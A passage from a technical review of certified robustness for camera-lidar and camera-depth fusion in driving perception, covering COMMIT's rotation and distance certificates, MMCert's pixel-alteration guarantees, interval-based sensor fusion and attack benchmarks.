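| CLOCs | Both | ±30° | 50.0% | 67.7% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | ±20° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FocalsConv | Both | ±30° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 30 degrees, FocalsConv always reports a car with high confidence, but COMMIT cannot certify a well-placed box in any scenario. CLOCs is the only detector with certified boxes at an IoU of 0.5, which it achieves in 33 of the 62 scenarios. It also has certified confidence of 0.8 in 31 scenarios. Huang and colleagues do not report how many scenarios have both guarantees, but the number must be between 2 and 31.

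To see how much of the loss in certification comes from real detection errors, the COMMIT evaluation also ran each smoothed detector at steps of 0.01 degrees and recorded its worst result. For FocalsConv, this search found a box with an IoU below 0.5 in every scenario from 15 degrees upwards, so no sound certificate was possible. At 10 degrees it found no such box, yet COMMIT still certified 0% of scenarios. MVX-Net shows the same gap over the whole range, including at 30 degrees, where its boxes passed the search in all 62 scenarios but none was certified. For CLOCs at 30 degrees, 98.4% of scenarios passed the search and 53.2% were certified.

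The loose IoU formula is a more likely cause of the gaps than the width of the 0.1-degree pieces, because the formula turns modest uncertainty about each coordinate into a large loss of guaranteed overlap. On 15 of the scenarios, Huang and colleagues divided smaller ranges into 600 pieces as well, which made the pieces three times narrower at ±10 degrees, but the certified shares stayed almost the same. No detector had a certified IoU of 0.8 in any scenario, even at 10 degrees.

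Because only one parameter varies, the search at 6,000 angles is already strong evidence. The certificate also covers the angles between those steps, which matters if the detector could fail within a gap of a hundredth of a degree. It rules out such a failure only if the inputs don't change unexpectedly within the gap.

### Results for a car at different distances

For changing distance, Huang and colleagues used noise of 0.5. The ranges below start at 10 metres.

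| Detector | Distance | Confidence ≥ 0.8 | Confidence ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 10–11 m | 64.5% | 83.9% | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| MonoCon | 10–15 m | 27.4% | 48.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | 10–11 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 10–11 m | 67.7% | 100% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| CLOCs | 10–15 m | 61.3% | 100% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | 10–11 m | 54.8% | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0% |
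| FocalsConv | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the four detectors in the table, CLOCs does best here on both confidence and box position. FocalsConv had certified confidence in every turning scenario but has none once the range extends to 15 metres. These are mostly real failures, since the search found that FocalsConv's confidence fell below 0.8 somewhere between 10 and 13 metres in all 62 scenarios, with and without smoothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on image features, which change a lot as the car moves away.

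MVX-Net also uses intermediate fusion, but it keeps a certified confidence of 0.8 in 85.5% of scenarios up to 15 metres. At an IoU of 0.5, none of its scenarios are certified at any range. The fusion stage alone therefore does not determine the result.

### Does adding a camera make a detector more robust?

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor detectors. This makes sense because each sensor can help where the other has trouble. In their examples, the camera-based MonoCon missed cars near objects of similar colour, such as a puddle, and the lidar-based SECOND had trouble when benches or grass were close to the car.

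The turning results do not support such a general conclusion. The most informative comparison is between CLOCs and SECOND, because CLOCs contains SECOND and adds a camera. For turns of up to 20 degrees, SECOND has a certified IoU of 0.5 in 100% of scenarios, compared with 69.4% for CLOCs. CLOCs does better only at larger angles. For a confidence of 0.8, CLOCs also falls behind the camera-only detector MonoCon at 30 degrees.

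SECOND looks worst on confidence, with a certified share of 0% at a threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, its certified share for turns of up to 10 degrees is 100%, so its guaranteed minimum confidence is between 0.5 and 0.8 in every scenario. The 0% means that SECOND gives noisy scenes lower scores, not that it misses the car. An engineer could lower the threshold, but that risks more false detections, which COMMIT does not measure. For distance, SECOND's certified share is 0% at a threshold of 0.5 but 100% at 0.2.

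The ranking of CLOCs and SECOND also changes with the noise level. When Huang and colleagues repeated the turning tests with noise of 0.5, the certified share of CLOCs at 20 degrees and an IoU of 0.5 rose from 69.4% to 91.9%, while SECOND's fell from 100% to 0%.

SECOND's strong result is in doubt. The main table gives it a certified share of 100% across all 62 scenarios, but the test with narrower pieces, which used 15 of the same scenarios, gives 0% at ±10 and ±20 degrees, even for an IoU of 0.3. A different noise level could explain the gap between the box results, but the confidence results of the 15-scenario test fit the lower noise level. Without the code, nobody can tell which figure is right. The published version has another impossible entry, a certified share of 99.7% for MVX-Net at 30 degrees, even though the search found only 93.5% of scenarios to be safe.

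COMMIT's formula also puts fusion detectors at a disadvantage, because a lidar-only detector has to allow only for the lidar change. In the example with terms of 0.3 and 0.4, a lidar-only detector would use Φ(−0.4), the 34th percentile, while a fusion detector has to use the 31st. Adding a camera therefore has to make the detector's output more stable just to compensate for the change in the camera image.

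Attack tests give little reason to assume that adding a second sensor is enough to make a detector robust. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024) attacked six camera-lidar detectors by changing only the camera image, and all six performed worse. In the strongest cases, mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and the score of a targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar designs and found that fusion does not inherently make them robust. It links the failures to designs that rely mainly on the camera. CLOCs shows that a fusion detector can have guarantees that its lidar part lacks, but whether it does depends on the design, the noise and the disturbance.

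### The endpoint assumption

The certificate depends on Mx and Mp, the largest changes anywhere within a piece, but COMMIT simulates only the ends of each piece. Huang and colleagues assume that if a piece is small enough, no two scenes in it differ by more than the scenes at its two ends, so they use the differences between those end scenes as Mx and Mp.

This is plausible for a smooth change, but it fails if something appears only in the middle. Suppose a thin aerial crosses one pixel as the car turns, so that the pixel's value is 0.2 at both ends and 0.9 halfway. The distance between the ends is 0, so COMMIT would use the median itself as its limit. The true change is 0.7, which with σx = 0.25 gives s = 2.8 and requires a percentile of 0.26%. The certificate would be invalid even if every other step were correct.

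Huang and colleagues write that the assumption is hard to prove, and they support it with plots. At six of the 15 places, they picked random pairs of images within small intervals and found that the two images at the ends of an interval differed more than the random pairs did. The rotation intervals were 0.06 degrees wide, narrower than the 0.1-degree pieces the certificates use. The distance intervals were 7 centimetres wide, wider than the 1-centimetre pieces the certificates use. They report no such check for lidar, although half of the assumption concerns lidar.

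Computing limits on every image between the two ends could replace the assumption for the camera. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does this for scenes built from Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. It carries linear bounds through the rendering steps to produce the darkest and brightest possible values for each pixel over a continuous range of camera positions. The gaps between these values would give a proven limit on Mx. The method handles images of more than 10,000 pixels, while COMMIT's have 5,568. However, the bounds become loose when the depth order of the blobs is uncertain, and the method would still leave Mp without a proof.

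### Lidar returns that appear and disappear

Lidar poses a more basic problem because the formula for Mp subtracts one point cloud from another. Huang and colleagues define the cloud as a 3 × N array of coordinates, with the same N at every angle. A simulated scanner does not naturally produce such an array, because the number and order of the returns can change as laser beams start or stop hitting the turning car. Huang and colleagues do not explain which return at one angle corresponds to which at the next.

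With 1,000 copies and the stated confidence, even the lowest score in the sample is a safe limit only if s is at most about 2.35. At σp = 0.25, the whole point cloud may therefore change by no more than 0.59, even if the image does not change. If a car turned by 0.1 degrees and all 1,200 returns from its back moved with it, each would travel about 4 millimetres and the cloud would change by 0.14, which is within the limit. But if a single beam that hit the edge of the car now reaches the road 3 metres behind it, that return alone changes the cloud by about five times the limit.

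Such jumps should be common. A 30-degree turn increases the car's visible width from 1.8 to 3.8 metres, so at a distance of 10 metres, roughly 1,300 more beams from a scanner like KITTI's hit it. That averages about four jumps in each of 300 pieces. If COMMIT had compared such scans return by return, with coordinates in metres, it could hardly have certified any lidar-based detector over the full range.

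The published certificates must therefore depend on some further step. Huang and colleagues may have scaled the coordinates, paired the returns in a way that reduces the distance, or moved the car's stored points instead of scanning the turned car. Pairing could be sound if the detector ignores the order of the points and the number of returns stays the same. Moving the stored points would certify the detector only on turned copies of those points, not on new scans of a turned car. The results for FocalsConv, CLOCs, MVX-Net and SECOND depend on this step, but MonoCon's do not because it uses no lidar.

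*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) may offer a better starting point. It derives an exact smoothing certificate for inputs that change both discretely and continuously. In principle, a lidar return appearing or disappearing could count as a discrete change, and the remaining points moving could count as a continuous one. However, the certificate covers a classifier's decision, so a detector would also need limits on how much its predicted box can change. The detector would also have to tolerate gaining or losing many returns at once.

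### Real scenes

As of December 2026, no later work appears to have removed the endpoint assumption for a fusion detector, or to have used real driving data to certify one against a turning or moving car. A real recording shows the car ahead at one angle and distance at a time, while COMMIT needs the same scene at hundreds of closely spaced angles or distances. Engineers could reconstruct a real scene digitally and turn the car in the reconstruction, but the certificate would then cover only the reconstruction, and they would need a separate limit on how far it differs from what the sensors would record.

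Recent work on real data improves test results but gives no guarantees. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that corrects the combined features of an existing camera-lidar detector. On nuScenes, this network raised mean average precision by 4.4% in low light and by 1.2% when camera images were missing. *SARFusion* (2026) sends each candidate object to whichever branch (camera, lidar or combined) seems most reliable in the scene.

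Either method could supply a base detector for COMMIT, which works with any network design. However, COMMIT covers only changes that result from the car's position, so certifying a detector against an attacker who alters pixels directly requires a different method, such as *MMCert* (2024).

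## Certifying road segmentation from images and depth when pixels are altered

*MMCert*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, gives a guarantee against an attacker who changes up to r₁ pixels of a camera image and up to r₂ pixels of the matching depth image to any value. A depth image stores a distance at each pixel instead of a colour. In their driving test, the network labels each camera pixel as road or not road, so the guarantee applies to the drivable surface and not to the cars on it. With the published settings, the guarantee covers at most 17 altered pixels in each image.

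### The vote over sampled pixels

MMCert extends PointGuard's random subsampling to two inputs. It picks k₁ pixels at random from the camera image and, independently, k₂ pixels from the depth image, blanks the rest, and runs the fusion network on the two images. After many such samples, each pixel gets the label the network gave it most often.

Let Q be the chance that a sample contains no altered pixel. With n pixels in each image,

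Q = C(n − r₁, k₁)/C(n, k₁) × C(n − r₂, k₂)/C(n, k₂).

As with PointGuard, the worst case is that every sample with an altered pixel, a share 1 − Q, switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. If their vote shares before the attack are pA and pB, the label is safe if

pA − pB ≥ 2(1 − Q),

leaving aside an exact tie. The lead pA − pB cannot exceed 1, so no certificate is possible once Q falls below one half.

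The images in the road test have 375 × 1,242 = 465,750 pixels. Wang and colleagues keep 9,000 camera pixels (1.9%) and 1,000 depth pixels (0.2%). Each altered pair, one pixel in each image, multiplies Q by about 0.981 × 0.998 = 0.979. Q is 0.511 for 31 pairs and falls just below one half, to 0.49997, for 32. The method can therefore certify against at most 31 altered pixels per image, even if every possible sample gives the same label.

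### Certifying 465,750 labels at once

The true vote shares are unknown, so each pixel's certificate has some chance of being wrong. If that chance were 0.1% for every pixel, one image could have up to 466 false certificates on average.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduces a method that uses smoothing with Gaussian noise to certify each pixel separately. Certifying the whole labelled image as a single answer fails because one unstable pixel is enough to change it. The method abstains on unstable pixels, which are common where two classes meet. It certified the correct label for up to 88% of pixels on Cityscapes, a set of street images.

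MMCert adopts their correction for multiple tests, the Holm-Bonferroni method. It computes the smallest failure probability at which each pixel's certificate would hold, then sorts these values in increasing order. The first must be below α/n, the second below α/(n − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first pixel that misses its threshold and abstains on that pixel and all later ones.

The chance of one or more false certificates in the image is then at most α. To see why, suppose m pixels are not stable. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has tested at most n − m others, so the threshold is at most α/m. Each of the m pixels has a p-value below that threshold with probability at most α/m, so the chance that any of them does is at most m · α/m = α.

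The simpler Bonferroni correction uses α/n for every pixel. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls Holm's version strictly better, but the gain is small here. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, Holm's threshold is ten times as large, which raises the limit from 15 altered pairs to 16 for a pixel with 99 of 100 votes.

### Why 100 samples reduce the limit to 17

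Wang and colleagues use 100 samples per image and α = 0.1%. The first pixel must pass at a significance level of 0.001/465,750, which the method halves because there are two labels, leaving about 10⁻⁹. A label with a true share of 81.3% would win all 100 votes with about that probability, since 0.813¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹. A unanimous vote is therefore enough to prove only that pA is at least 0.813 and pB at most 0.187, a lead of 0.627.

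The certificate holds for 17 altered pairs, where 2(1 − Q) is 0.616, but fails for 18, where it is 0.646. All unanimous pixels have the same failure probability, so with 18 altered pairs the procedure stops at the first unanimous pixel and certifies nothing in the image. Using 1,000 samples would raise the limit to 30 altered pairs but require ten times the computation.

The guarantee also applies to the label that an unlimited number of samples would give. With 17 altered pairs, a certified pixel may keep its label in as few as 50.5% of samples, so a new vote of 100 samples on the attacked image could be wrong about 40% of the time. A deployed system would need to take more samples or abstain when the vote is close.

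*MMCert* prints an incorrect formula for the upper limit on the runner-up's share. The formula uses the wrong parameters of the beta distribution and treats a label that received none of the 100 votes as impossible. With that limit, the method would appear to certify up to 24 altered pairs instead of 17. The paper plots its road results as curves for r₁ from 0 to 25 without stating values in the text. If the code uses the correct limit, the curves for r₁ = r₂ must drop to zero at 18.

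The paper does give some values for its other task, recognising emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. More than 40% of test clips are certified when the attacker alters 8 frames of each kind, and none when the attacker alters 10. These results fit both the correct formula, which allows at most 8 altered frames of each kind, and the misprinted one, which allows at most 9, so they don't show which version the code uses.

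### Tests on road images

The fusion network, SNE-RoadSeg (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), converts the depth image into surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, because a road is nearly flat and its normals point in nearly the same direction. One encoder processes the camera image and another processes the normals, and the network adds their features at several levels.

Wang and colleagues retrained the road segmentation network on images with most pixels blanked, since the original performs poorly on them. KITTI publishes no labels for its road test images, so they split the 289 labelled images into 231 for training and 58 for testing.

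They report three scores, each a guaranteed minimum averaged over the test images. All three count an uncertified pixel as an error. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which the method correctly certifies 30 as road and 50 as not road.

- Certified pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that are correct and certified, here 80%.
- Certified IoU divides the certified road pixels by everything not certified as background, here 30/50 = 60%.
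- Certified F-score counts the certified road pixels twice, in both the numerator and the denominator, here 60/(60 + 20) = 75%.

On all three, MMCert beat randomized ablation at every attack size compared. Levine and Feizi developed randomized ablation for single images. Here it pools the pixels of both images and draws 10,000, about 5,000 from each.

The next table applies the corrected formula to the three splits of 10,000 pixels that Wang and colleagues tried. It gives the largest r₁ that can be certified with 100 samples.

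| Camera and depth pixels kept | r₂ = r₁ | r₂ = 2r₁ | r₂ = 3r₁ | r₂ = 4r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 7,500 and 2,500 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

This matches what they observed. The three splits performed about equally when the attacker altered as many depth pixels as camera pixels, and the 9 to 1 split did best when the attacker altered more depth pixels. They advise sampling less from the input that is easier to attack, as long as accuracy on unaltered images does not drop.

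Randomized ablation has the same limits as the first row, so part of MMCert's advantage comes from choosing the split to suit the attack. That choice cannot explain why MMCert also did better at r₁ = r₂, where the limits are equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that keeping a fixed number of pixels from each image makes the network more stable, but under randomized ablation that number typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50, or 1%. The two base networks were also trained on different samples, which may matter more.

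In the emotion test, randomized ablation certified nothing when the attacker altered 8 frames of each kind. With Wang and colleagues' settings, it could not have certified anything against that attack, even with unanimous votes.

### How much the depth image contributes

SNE-RoadSeg was built for dense depth images. It computes the normal at a pixel by comparing the depths of its left and right neighbours, and of those above and below. When a random sample keeps 0.2% of the depth pixels, only about two pixels in the image still have both their left and right neighbours. Unless the code fills the gaps after sampling, the normals are meaningless almost everywhere.

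The retrained network may therefore find the road mainly from the 9,000 camera pixels. The certificate would still be valid, since the vote argument holds regardless of how the network works, but it would be weak evidence about fusion. A test without the depth image would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

The certified scores also cannot be compared with KITTI's public ranking, which tests networks on complete images. SNE-RoadSeg ranked second there in 2020, with an F-score of 96.75%. At least nine entries now score higher on cvlibs' *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, including its successor SNE-RoadSeg+ at 96.95%.

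### From depth pixels to lidar returns

The guarantee is stated in terms of altered depth pixels, but someone attacking a lidar scanner changes lidar returns. According to *Deep Cost Ray Fusion for Sparse Depth Video Completion* (2024), KITTI's lidar samples cover only about 5% of a camera image of this size, or roughly 23,000 pixels. Most pixels in a dense depth image are therefore filled in rather than measured. *MMCert* attributes the depth images to a lidar sensor but does not describe how they were filled in, and Fan and colleagues describe the KITTI road data only as real-world colour and depth images.

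How far one false return spreads depends on the filling method. *DFuseNet* (2019), a depth-completion network, first fills its sparse input with morphological windows, which spread a measured value to nearby blank pixels. A 5 × 5 window can spread one return to 25 pixels. If the whole image is divided evenly among the returns, each accounts for about 20 pixels, so altering a single return already exceeds a limit of 17 depth pixels. A neural network that fills the gaps could spread the change further.

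If the camera image is untouched (r₁ = 0), the formula's limit rises to 174 altered depth pixels, or about eight returns at 20 pixels each. The smallest hardware attack mentioned earlier injected 140 false points.

Sampling the returns before filling the gaps would avoid this multiplication. The theorem already covers this, because its elements can be 3D points that are added, deleted or changed. At the same sampling rate of 0.2%, about 170 returns could change if the camera image stayed the same. But each sample would contain only about 50 returns from the entire scene, and nobody appears to have tested whether a road network can use so few. Later hardware attacks injected thousands of points, which is still far above this limit.

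### Two claims to be first

*MMCert*, posted by Huang and colleagues on 4 March 2024, and *COMMIT*, posted by Wang and colleagues on 28 March, both claim to be first. COMMIT can claim the first certificate for camera-lidar detectors against a turning or moving car. MMCert claims the first certified defence for multi-modal models against adversarial attacks. That claim is too broad, because COMMIT also certifies models with two inputs against an adversary who chooses the worst angle or distance. MMCert's results support a narrower claim, to the first certificate that lets an attacker arbitrarily alter a limited number of elements in each input.

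The abstract of COMMIT's 2025 conference version still says that no certified defence exists for multi-sensor fusion systems, although MMCert had already been published with a test on a network that fuses camera and depth images.

### Successors

As of December 2026, no later work appears to have extended MMCert to raw lidar returns or repeated its road test with a newer network. The closest successor, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, deals with text and images. It limits how many words the attacker can change and the Euclidean length of the change to the image, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly but cannot alter a few pixels by arbitrarily large amounts.

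Its tests also exposed a weakness of independent sampling. They used memes whose picture and caption are harmless alone but harmful together. An MMCert-style baseline certified none of them at any sampling rate, because the network rarely recognised the harmful combination in the samples. Road segmentation is less prone to this problem, since a sparse sample of the camera image may be enough to show where the road is. A detector that has to match a few lidar returns to a small, distant pedestrian in the image could have the same problem as the meme classifier.

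## Proofs about fusion after each sensor has decided

MMCert and COMMIT treat a fusion network as a single function with two inputs. If the camera and the lidar instead have separate detectors and a fixed rule combines their answers, engineers can certify each detector separately by any suitable method, then deduce the guarantee for the pair by simple logic.

### Either sensor or both

If a car reports an obstacle whenever at least one detector finds it, the car misses an obstacle only when both detectors do. A certificate that one detector will not miss the obstacle is therefore enough, whatever happens to the other sensor's data. Ruling out a false obstacle takes a certificate for each detector, because a false detection by either one is enough to create it. If the car instead reports an obstacle only when both detectors find it, ruling out a miss takes certificates for both detectors,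 while ruling out a false obstacle takes a certificate for only one.

Suppose the camera detector has a no-miss certificate in 75% of test scenes and the lidar detector has one in 60%. Then both have certificates in at least 75 + 60 − 100 = 35% of the scenes and at most 60%.

| Rule | Guaranteed no miss, smallest overlap | If independent | Guaranteed no miss, largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 100% | 90% | 75% |
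| Both sensors | 35% | 45% | 60% |

The two detectors are unlikely to be independent, because a distant or half-hidden car is hard for both to detect, so the true figures are probably closer to the last column.

Smoothing certificates also have a failure probability. If it is at most 0.1% for each detector, it can reach 0.2% for the either-sensor rule, which accepts a certificate from either detector. For the both-sensor rule it remains at most 0.1%, because a false guarantee requires a certificate for a detector that can miss, and that detector receives one with probability at most 0.1%.

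Certifying the two detectors separately over a whole turn can understate how well they work together. If the camera detector misses a turning car only between 10 and 12 degrees and the lidar detector misses it only between 25 and 28, neither can be certified for the whole turn. But at least one detector always finds the car, so the either-sensor rule does not miss it. Certifying each detector on short pieces of the turn and applying the rule to each piece proves that the car is detected throughout the turn.

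For turns of up to 30 degrees, the camera detector MonoCon had a certified confidence of at least 0.5 in 57 of 62 scenarios from Huang and colleagues, and the lidar detector SECOND did in 39. A fixed rule that accepts a detection from either sensor would keep that guarantee in at least 57 scenarios, compared with 42 for CLOCs, which learns how to combine its detectors. However, the fixed rule would also pass on every false detection from either sensor.

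### When two boxes must match

Under the both-sensor rule, the car must also decide whether the two detectors have found the same object. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual test. The system projects the lidar box onto the image and accepts the pair if the two boxes' IoU exceeds a threshold.

Certificates for the two boxes can guarantee a match, but only if they are strong. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so for a camera box A, a projected lidar box B and the true box T,

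IoU(A, B) ≥ IoU(A, T) + IoU(B, T) − 1.

If two boxes each have an IoU of 0.8 with the true box, their IoU with each other is at least 0.6. If each has an IoU of only 0.5 with the true box, they may not overlap at all, since one could cover the left half of the car and the other the right half. Guaranteeing a match at a threshold of 0.5 therefore requires certified IoUs that average more than 0.75. COMMIT certified no detector at 0.8, and its certificates apply to 3D boxes, not to their outlines in the image.

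### Three distances, one of them false

A fusion rule can also combine measurements of a quantity such as distance. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval and is correct if the interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the combined interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the reported intervals.

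Say the car ahead is 30 metres away, and one of three sensors may be wrong:

- The camera reports 27 to 31 metres.
- The radar reports 29.5 to 30.5 metres.
- The lidar, which an attacker has deceived, reports 26.5 to 26.9 metres.

The algorithm finds the values that at least two intervals contain. Only the camera and radar intervals overlap, so the result is 29.5 to 30.5 metres. The lidar interval lies entirely outside this result, which proves that the lidar is wrong.

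If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so the combined interval always contains it too. Rushby checked this argument with the proof assistant PVS in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (2002).

Rushby also discusses a practical weakness. If the false lidar interval moves 20 centimetres further away, to 26.7 to 27.1 metres, it overlaps the camera interval. Values between 27 and 27.1 metres then lie in two intervals, so the result jumps to 27 to 30.5 metres. This moves one end by 2.5 metres, which could make a car brake abruptly. The lidar fault also goes undetected, because the lidar interval overlaps the result. An alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier takes the (f + 1)-th largest lower limit and the (f + 1)-th smallest upper limit. It avoids the jump because it gives 27 to 30.5 metres both before and after the lidar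 interval moves, but its initial interval is wider.

When fewer than half the sensors are wrong, a false sensor cannot widen the result beyond the range that the correct sensors cover. Any value in at least n − f intervals lies in at least n − 2f correct ones, and n − 2f is then at least one. In the example, the result can never extend beyond 27 to 31 metres, the range that the camera and radar cover. Marzullo proved that, under the same condition, the result is no wider than some sensor's interval, though that sensor may be faulty. With fewer than a third wrong, the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval. This stronger guarantee requires four sensors to tolerate one fault.

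### Why two sensors cannot outvote each other

If the radar is removed and the lidar reports 20 to 20.4 metres while the camera reports 27 to 31, one of them is wrong. With n = 2 and f = 1, a value needs to lie in only one interval, so the result runs from 20 to 31 metres. The attacker can widen it further by moving the lidar interval.

No fusion rule can tell from the two readings alone which one is false. A car at 30 metres with a false lidar reading produces the same two readings as a car at 20.2 metres with a false camera reading, so a result that is always right must include both distances. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) has the same limit. Its guarantee requires N − 2q ≥ 1, where N is the number of sensors and q is the number under attack, so it does not cover two sensors with one under attack, where N − 2q = 0.

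The argument also applies to detection. If only the lidar detector reports an obstacle, either the obstacle is real and the camera is deceived, or the road is clear and the lidar is deceived. Accepting a report from either sensor risks a false obstacle, and requiring both sensors to agree risks missing a real one. Adding a third detector and taking a two-out-of-three vote would prevent both errors as long as at least two detectors are right.

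In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) narrow the fused interval using earlier readings and a limit on how fast the measured quantity can change. If the last result was 29.5 to 30.5 metres and the distance can change by at most 0.5 metres between readings, the new distance must lie between 29 and 31 metres. That cuts the widened result of 27 to 30.5 metres down to 29 to 30.5. Ivanov and colleagues proved that using past readings never makes the interval wider, and they tested the method on an unmanned ground robot. With only two sensors, however, the range allowed by earlier readings grows by 0.5 metres at each end with every new reading, so an attacker can still widen the interval gradually.

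They also found that attacking the least precise sensors doesn't help an attacker in the worst case, and they advise protecting the most precise ones first. For distance, that would usually mean the lidar. Park, Ivanov and colleagues later developed a method that allows for sensors that fail only briefly and detects attacks from pairs of readings that contradict each other.

All these guarantees assume that a correct sensor's interval contains the true value. A physical sensor can have a specified accuracy, but a neural network that estimates distance from an image does not. Robustness certificates do not provide one, because a stable output can still be wrong. Interval fusion also assumes that every sensor has measured the same object, so it cannot help when a detector misses the object.

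### When the combination is learned

A learned rule need not respect either sensor's certificate. Imagine that training produces a rule that reports an obstacle if

0.8 × camera score + 0.2 × lidar score > 0.5,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Even if a certificate keeps the lidar score at 1, the lidar contributes only 0.2, and an attacker who pushes the camera score to 0 hides the obstacle. Certificates for both scores can still work together. If the camera score stays above 0.5 and the lidar score above 0.7, the total stays above 0.54. So a learned rule requires limits on the scores themselves, which the verifier then carries through the rule.

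*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows in a linear model why training may produce such an imbalance. The quantity to predict depends on three pieces of information: one from only the first source, one from only the second, and one that both share. If these have weights 1, 6 and 10, the model must split the weight of 10 between the sources, and any split predicts perfectly on clean data. Once random noise affects one source, the error depends on the split. The table gives the expected squared error in units of the noise variance.

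| Split of the shared weight | Noise on source 1 | Noise on source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 136 |
| 5 and 5 | 26 | 61 |
| 6.75 and 3.25 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

Kim and Ghosh derived a formula for the split with the smallest value in the worst-case column, which here is the split in the last row. The even split works best against noise on both sources at once, so training against that noise does not give the best protection against a single faulty sensor. The result is exact for linear regression with random noise, but it concerns average error and does not certify any particular input.

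For neural networks, they report measurements but no proofs. They tested AVOD, a camera-lidar detector, on KITTI with strong noise on one sensor at a time and recorded the lower of the two scores. For cars in KITTI's easy category, average precision fell from 76.4 on clean data to 47.4 with noise. Training with noise on both sensors raised the noisy score to 61.5, and training with noise on one sensor at a time raised it to 71.7, with almost no loss on clean data. For cars in the moderate category, training with noise on one sensor at a time raised the noisy score from 41.8 to 62.1 but cut the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1.

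Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, do prove a certificate for a neural network. Their classifier has one encoder for each input and a linear layer that adds up the results. Let m be the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, and let η₁ and η₂ limit how fast each input can change that lead. The prediction then cannot switch to the wrong class while the combined Euclidean change to both inputs stays below

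m/√(η₁² + η₂²).

With m = 1, η₁ = 4 and η₂ = 3, the radius is 0.2. It is 0.25 if only the first input changes and 0.33 if only the second does. A full certificate requires repeating the calculation for every wrong class and taking the smallest radius.

For a camera and a lidar, it makes more sense to limit the two changes separately, since one is measured in pixel values and the other in metres. The same reasoning shows that any pair of changes d₁ and d₂ is safe if η₁d₁ + η₂d₂ < m. In the example, changes of 0.1 and 0.15 are safe because they reduce the lead of 1 by at most 0.85, although their Euclidean norm is 0.18, close to the combined radius.

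Training tends to give more weight to the input that is easier to learn from. If that input is also easy to disturb, its η dominates the theorem's formula, and it can become the weak point. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, a network with ordinary training classified 64.3% of clips correctly. An attack on the images lowered this to 61.6%, and an attack on the sound lowered it to 11.0%. A training method based on the theorem raised the three figures to 75.8%, 68.2% and 32.7%. The accuracies under attack were measured against particular attacks and are not certified.

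Yang and colleagues used ResNet18 image networks as encoders for sound and video or for video and optical flow, but not for lidar. A PointNet could serve as the lidar encoder if someone computed a valid limit on its rate of change, though they describe computing such limits as computationally demanding in general. A voxel encoder would not qualify because its output jumps when a point crosses a cell border. The theorem also does not cover networks that mix the inputs before the final layer, as transformers often do and feature-level fusion does by design.

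### Tests of real fusion networks

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. Those few provide little evidence that a fusion network is as robust as its more robust sensor. The attacks described earlier on six camera-lidar detectors, for example, reduced performance even though the lidar data was intact.

The 2026 study *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* disturbed one sensor at a time in five designs that learn how to combine the sensors. Two of the designs detect objects, and the table gives their mean average precision on nuScenes, where the camera disturbance is a strong vertical motion blur.

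| Detector | Clean, camera tests | Blurred camera | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points removed | Radar depths wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 |
| RADIANT | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 |

The clean scores differ between the two sets of tests, so only the relative losses are comparable. Both detectors lost 25% of their clean score with a blurred camera and at most 8% with the disturbed radar. The losses with the disturbed radar are small because these detectors make little use of the radar, so they are not evidence that the detectors could rely on it if the camera failed.

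The blur may do more harm than the table shows. RADIANT's score levels off at about 0.27 under almost every kind of strong blur, possibly because the tests altered only the front camera's images and the other cameras still contributed detections. The other three designs, which estimate depth, fared worse, and the average error of one rose fivefold under the same blur.

*Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven camera-lidar systems, including CLOCs, and found that tightly coupled designs were less robust when one signal was partly or completely lost. Small errors in sensor alignment or timing could also make the systems fail. Designs that exchange internal features were more robust in some of the other tests, but late fusion was easier to repair.

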